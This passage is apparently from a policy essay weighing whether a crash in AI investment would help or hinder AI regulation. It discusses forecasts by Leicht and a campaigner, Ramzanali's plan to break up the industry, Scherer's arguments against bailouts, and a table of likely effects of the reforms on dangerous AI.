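These events don't show that a market fall encourages regulation, because the companies signed the accord and the voters rejected the data centres before the worst of the fall. The votes may even have helped to cause it, since shares dropped sharply two days later. Bills in Congress also take months to prepare, and AI had become much more capable in the meantime, which gave legislators a reason to act regardless of share prices.

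There was also no downturn. Output was still growing fast, so most voters had not lost a job or a home to the fall in share prices. These events show only that a sharp market fall does not always stop AI policy at once. If, in the coming months, an AI company running short of cash dismissed its new auditors, or the bills' sponsors began to worry about jobs in the AI industry, that would be some evidence that a bust weakens governments' ability to govern AI.

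The data-centre votes show that people can turn against part of the AI industry during a boom. Barnett acknowledges that job losses or misuse of AI could outweigh the public support that comes with dependence. But the voters were objecting to their electricity bills, not to dangerous AI, and a developer refused permission in one county can apply in another.

### Whether a crash would discredit the warnings

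Leicht thinks a bust would lead politicians to conclude that AI had failed, even as the technology kept improving. He thinks a bust could begin without any bad news about AI, because investors have bet on futures that can't all come true. Some are betting that a few countries will run AI for the whole world, and others that every country will build its own data centres. Once either future looks unlikely, the investors who bet on it will sell. AI companies also rely on governments for permits and contracts, so if officials lose interest, more investors will leave, and officials will then lose still more interest.

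He thinks a crash would badly hurt safety policy because neither side of American politics fully accepts the case for it. Many on the right dislike regulation, while many on the left doubt that AI is advancing as fast as Silicon Valley claims. A crash would confirm the left's doubts without making the right more willing to regulate.

Leicht expects policies that promote AI to lose support too. Environmentalists, trade unions and copyright campaigners could say that the government had fallen for hype. He advises people who have made bold predictions about AI to keep quiet for a while after a crash. They could accurately explain that the technology was still advancing, but this would remind officials of the predictions that seemed to have failed.

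His forecast depends on AI continuing to improve without politicians noticing. That was easier to imagine soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, when he was writing and policymakers kept asking whether the model was a flop. AI systems are far more capable now, and many officials and their staff use them at work, so a fall in share prices would be less likely to convince them that the technology doesn't work.

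Politicians could still miss the most important progress. Leading companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, and Leicht thinks some of the most serious risks come from how companies use AI internally. If a bust made companies release products more slowly while their internal systems kept improving, the public would see stagnation. It would then be especially hard to pass rules requiring companies to report what they have built, even though the hidden progress would make those rules particularly useful.

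His advice to keep quiet also has a drawback. If the experts on dangerous AI withdrew after a crash, the chance for reform might pass before they returned, and Congress would write its reforms with help from whoever was left.

Progress might also slow, because AI companies depend more on borrowing now than when Leicht wrote. If lenders stopped lending, some developers would have to cancel training runs. That would give governments more time, partly making up for politicians' loss of interest.

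### Whether a crash would weaken the companies

Some people who fear advanced AI hope a crash would instead help governments restrict it. One campaigner argued in 2024 that a crash would be the best opportunity to do so, apart from a disaster or near-disaster caused by AI. The campaigner expected companies to run out of money, journalists to turn on them, and executives to be too busy saving the business to fight regulation. For a short time, campaigners could win limits on computing power, bans on taking people's data to train AI, protections for workers and legal liability for harmful products.

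The campaigner agreed with Leicht that the public would become sceptical about AGI and that rules aimed specifically at AGI would be harder to pass. But artists, environmentalists and badly treated workers have their own complaints about AI companies. A limit on computing power would restrain dangerous AI even if most people who supported the limit only wanted to save electricity.

This plan assumes that a company short of money loses influence, but lobbying costs little compared with building data centres. If the industry spent $200 million a year on politics, that would be about 0.03% of the $700 billion a year it might spend on data centres. Even if a bust halved that $700 billion, the industry would have plenty left for lobbying. The largest companies also earn huge profits from advertising, online shopping and business software, and those profits would continue after an AI crash.

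A scandal would probably weaken AI companies' political influence more than financial losses would. Accountants stopped resisting reform in 2002 because a huge fraud had made their case indefensible, not because they had run out of money. If AI companies only lost their shareholders' money, members of Congress could keep taking their calls.

A crash might also weaken the alliance. Many who voted against data centres in November 2026 were objecting to new construction. A bust would stop much of that construction without any new law, and the electricians and builders it put out of work would want construction to resume. Some unions and towns that had opposed the industry might then ask the government to help it.

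The campaigner later became less hopeful, expecting the incoming Trump administration to back AI companies because of its ties to technology investors. Such backing would make a rescue more likely, and a rescue would leave the companies with much of their influence.

### Reforms that are ready for a crash

Ramzanali has the most detailed plan for what Congress should do after a crash. In *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, Hendrix (2026) introduces an interview with Ramzanali by calling a crash "a significant policy opportunity" for reforming the technology industry. Ramzanali cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress assembled quickly after the 2008 financial crisis, as a warning. The largest American banks are now bigger than they were before the crisis.

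Some of the proposals address possible causes of the crash. Congress would ban circular deals, in which a chipmaker invests in its own customers, if they were a direct cause. Under the proposals, it would also ban large loans that don't disclose where the money comes from, and stop companies from hiding debt in separate legal entities. States would stop subsidising data centres, which in Missouri can avoid all state and local sales tax by bringing $25 million of investment and ten jobs. The Justice Department would prosecute any fraud, though Ramzanali says there is currently no evidence of criminal fraud.

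Other proposals would require companies that develop AI to give up their data centres and chip businesses, and Nvidia to sell its stakes in AI developers. Alphabet would probably sell Google Cloud, and Microsoft would split off its cloud business. Ramzanali argues that an independent cloud company would have less reason to finance AI development that might never be profitable, so overbuilding would be less likely.

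The plan would also regulate AI models, cloud computing and chips a little like railways or electricity. Companies selling them would have to serve customers on equal terms and let competing products work together, and cloud companies would have to check their customers' identities. A new agency would enforce rules on privacy, competition and transparency. Vanderbilt Law School's *Congress should start planning for a potential AI crash*, a summary of the plan, warns that companies short of revenue would look for more exploitative ways to make money. Ramzanali wants Congress to ban advertising, prices and wages based on surveillance before that happens. The plan also offers workers more generous unemployment insurance, a public jobs programme and limits on monitoring by employers.

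The plan depends on a crash giving Congress both the will to break up the industry and enough independence from it to do so. Ramzanali's own account of banking suggests this is optimistic. After 2008, members of both parties introduced bills to separate commercial and investment banking again, and the 2016 Republican platform endorsed the idea, but none of the bills advanced. The large banks were then among the least popular institutions in the country. Congress would probably find it no easier to break up companies whose products most Americans use every day.

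### The fight over bailouts

Congress may spend the first weeks after a crash arguing about whether to save AI companies. Scherer, who wrote the report against bailouts for the Open Markets Institute, expects the industry to ask for help in ways that don't look like a bailout. In the conversation with The Capitol Forum, he separates overt bailouts, like the 2008 bank rescue, from covert ones. Airlines got both kinds after the terrorist attacks of 2001. Congress gave them money, and when that wasn't enough, regulators let struggling airlines merge, which kept them in business but left passengers with fewer choices and higher fares.

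Scherer sees the same pattern in AI. Late in 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee loans for AI infrastructure, then backed away from the idea after public criticism. Scherer thinks the industry then began asking for government and military contracts, using the war with Iran as a justification. Such contracts could let the government buy data centres just as their value was falling.

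Scherer argues that the government can safely let technology companies fail, because they don't hold people's bank deposits or lend small businesses money to pay wages. Even Nvidia could go through ordinary bankruptcy, in which a court sells its assets or reorganises its debts. If large financial firms got into trouble too, the government could use the Dodd-Frank Act's procedure for closing them. Another possibility is "speed bankruptcy", in which shareholders lose everything overnight and bondholders become the new owners, so the company can keep operating.

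He adds that help should go to ordinary people who would otherwise pay for the crash. Electricity companies have built power lines for data centres and expect the centres to cover the cost. If the data centres closed, households might have to pay instead. That would make people angry with AI companies even if they owned no shares, and the cost would be hard to blame on a safety rule.

This advice suits a chipmaker better than an AI developer. If a developer failed, its most valuable asset might be an AI model with dangerous abilities, and bondholders who knew nothing about safety might end up owning it. Barnett notes that nobody can reliably verify that a company has deleted every copy of a model, so a copy could leak through dismissed staff or a careless buyer. A government that let AI developers fail would need to plan for what happened to their models as well as their debts.

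Bailouts face opposition from the right as well as the left. *When the AI bubble bursts, guess who pays*, published by the right-wing news site The Blaze, objects that taxpayers take the risks while private companies keep the profits. The Revolving Door Project, a left-leaning watchdog, warns that politicians who don't firmly oppose bailouts may lead voters to reject both parties. If that is right, a bailout would damage trust in the government that has to regulate AI companies, as well as keeping those companies strong enough to resist regulation.

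A rescue would, however, give the government unusual power over the companies. Ramzanali opposes bailouts but says the public should get something in return for any help, such as shares. A government could also demand safety tests or a limit on training more powerful systems, and a company facing bankruptcy would find it hard to refuse. The government would have to make these demands before handing over the money. If it took shares, it would then have a financial reason to want the company to grow.

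### Rules for debt or rules for dangerous AI

Most of the reforms proposed for an AI crash are about debt, monopoly or privacy. None of the eight parts of Ramzanali's plan deals mainly with dangerous AI abilities, and Scherer is openly sceptical about such abilities. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, he complains that policymakers who criticise AI still accept that it will transform the world. In the conversation with The Capitol Forum, he doubted that language models could ever automate most office work, but their progress since then has made that position much harder to defend.

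Rules written for other reasons could still affect the most advanced AI, for better or worse. The table lists the most likely effects of some of these proposals, though none has been tried on AI at this scale.

| Proposal | Problem it is meant to solve | Possible effect on dangerous AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban chipmakers from investing in their customers | Inflated sales and shared losses | Less money for training, so slower progress |
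| Separate AI developers from data centres | Overbuilding and monopoly | Cloud companies would have less reason to hide a customer's forbidden training run |
| Turn bankrupt data centres into a public cloud | Wasted equipment | Chips would stay where inspectors could find them, and public testers could use them |
| Check the identity of cloud customers | Security and misuse | Regulators could more easily see who was training large systems |
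| Make AI companies serve all customers equally | Unfair treatment of competitors | Companies might struggle to refuse dangerous customers without a safety exception |
| Speed bankruptcy | Expensive bailouts | Dangerous models could quickly pass to unprepared owners |

So Leicht's forecast and the campaigner's differ less than they seem to. A crash could make politicians dismiss talk of catastrophe and still lead them to slow the industry down. Whether that made AI safer would depend on details such as who ended up with the chips, which few people arguing about debt would be considering.

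After a bust, the rules that passed would largely depend on whom or what people blamed, as they did after earlier crashes. Hidden debts are one likely target, and financial regulators are another. *The AI bubble could burst — and take the economy with it*, a newspaper article by Scherer and a co-author, argues that these regulators are inflating the bubble. But if people blamed the voters who had blocked data centres, the industry could ask for relief from rules instead.

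Supporters of safety rules are better prepared for a crash than they were a year ago, because all three proposals in Congress include a regulator that could test and block dangerous models. Ramzanali's digital regulator would not do this, but Congress could combine the two regulators or give the new agency safety duties later. That would be easier than creating another agency, provided the new one hired some engineers along with its accountants and competition lawyers.
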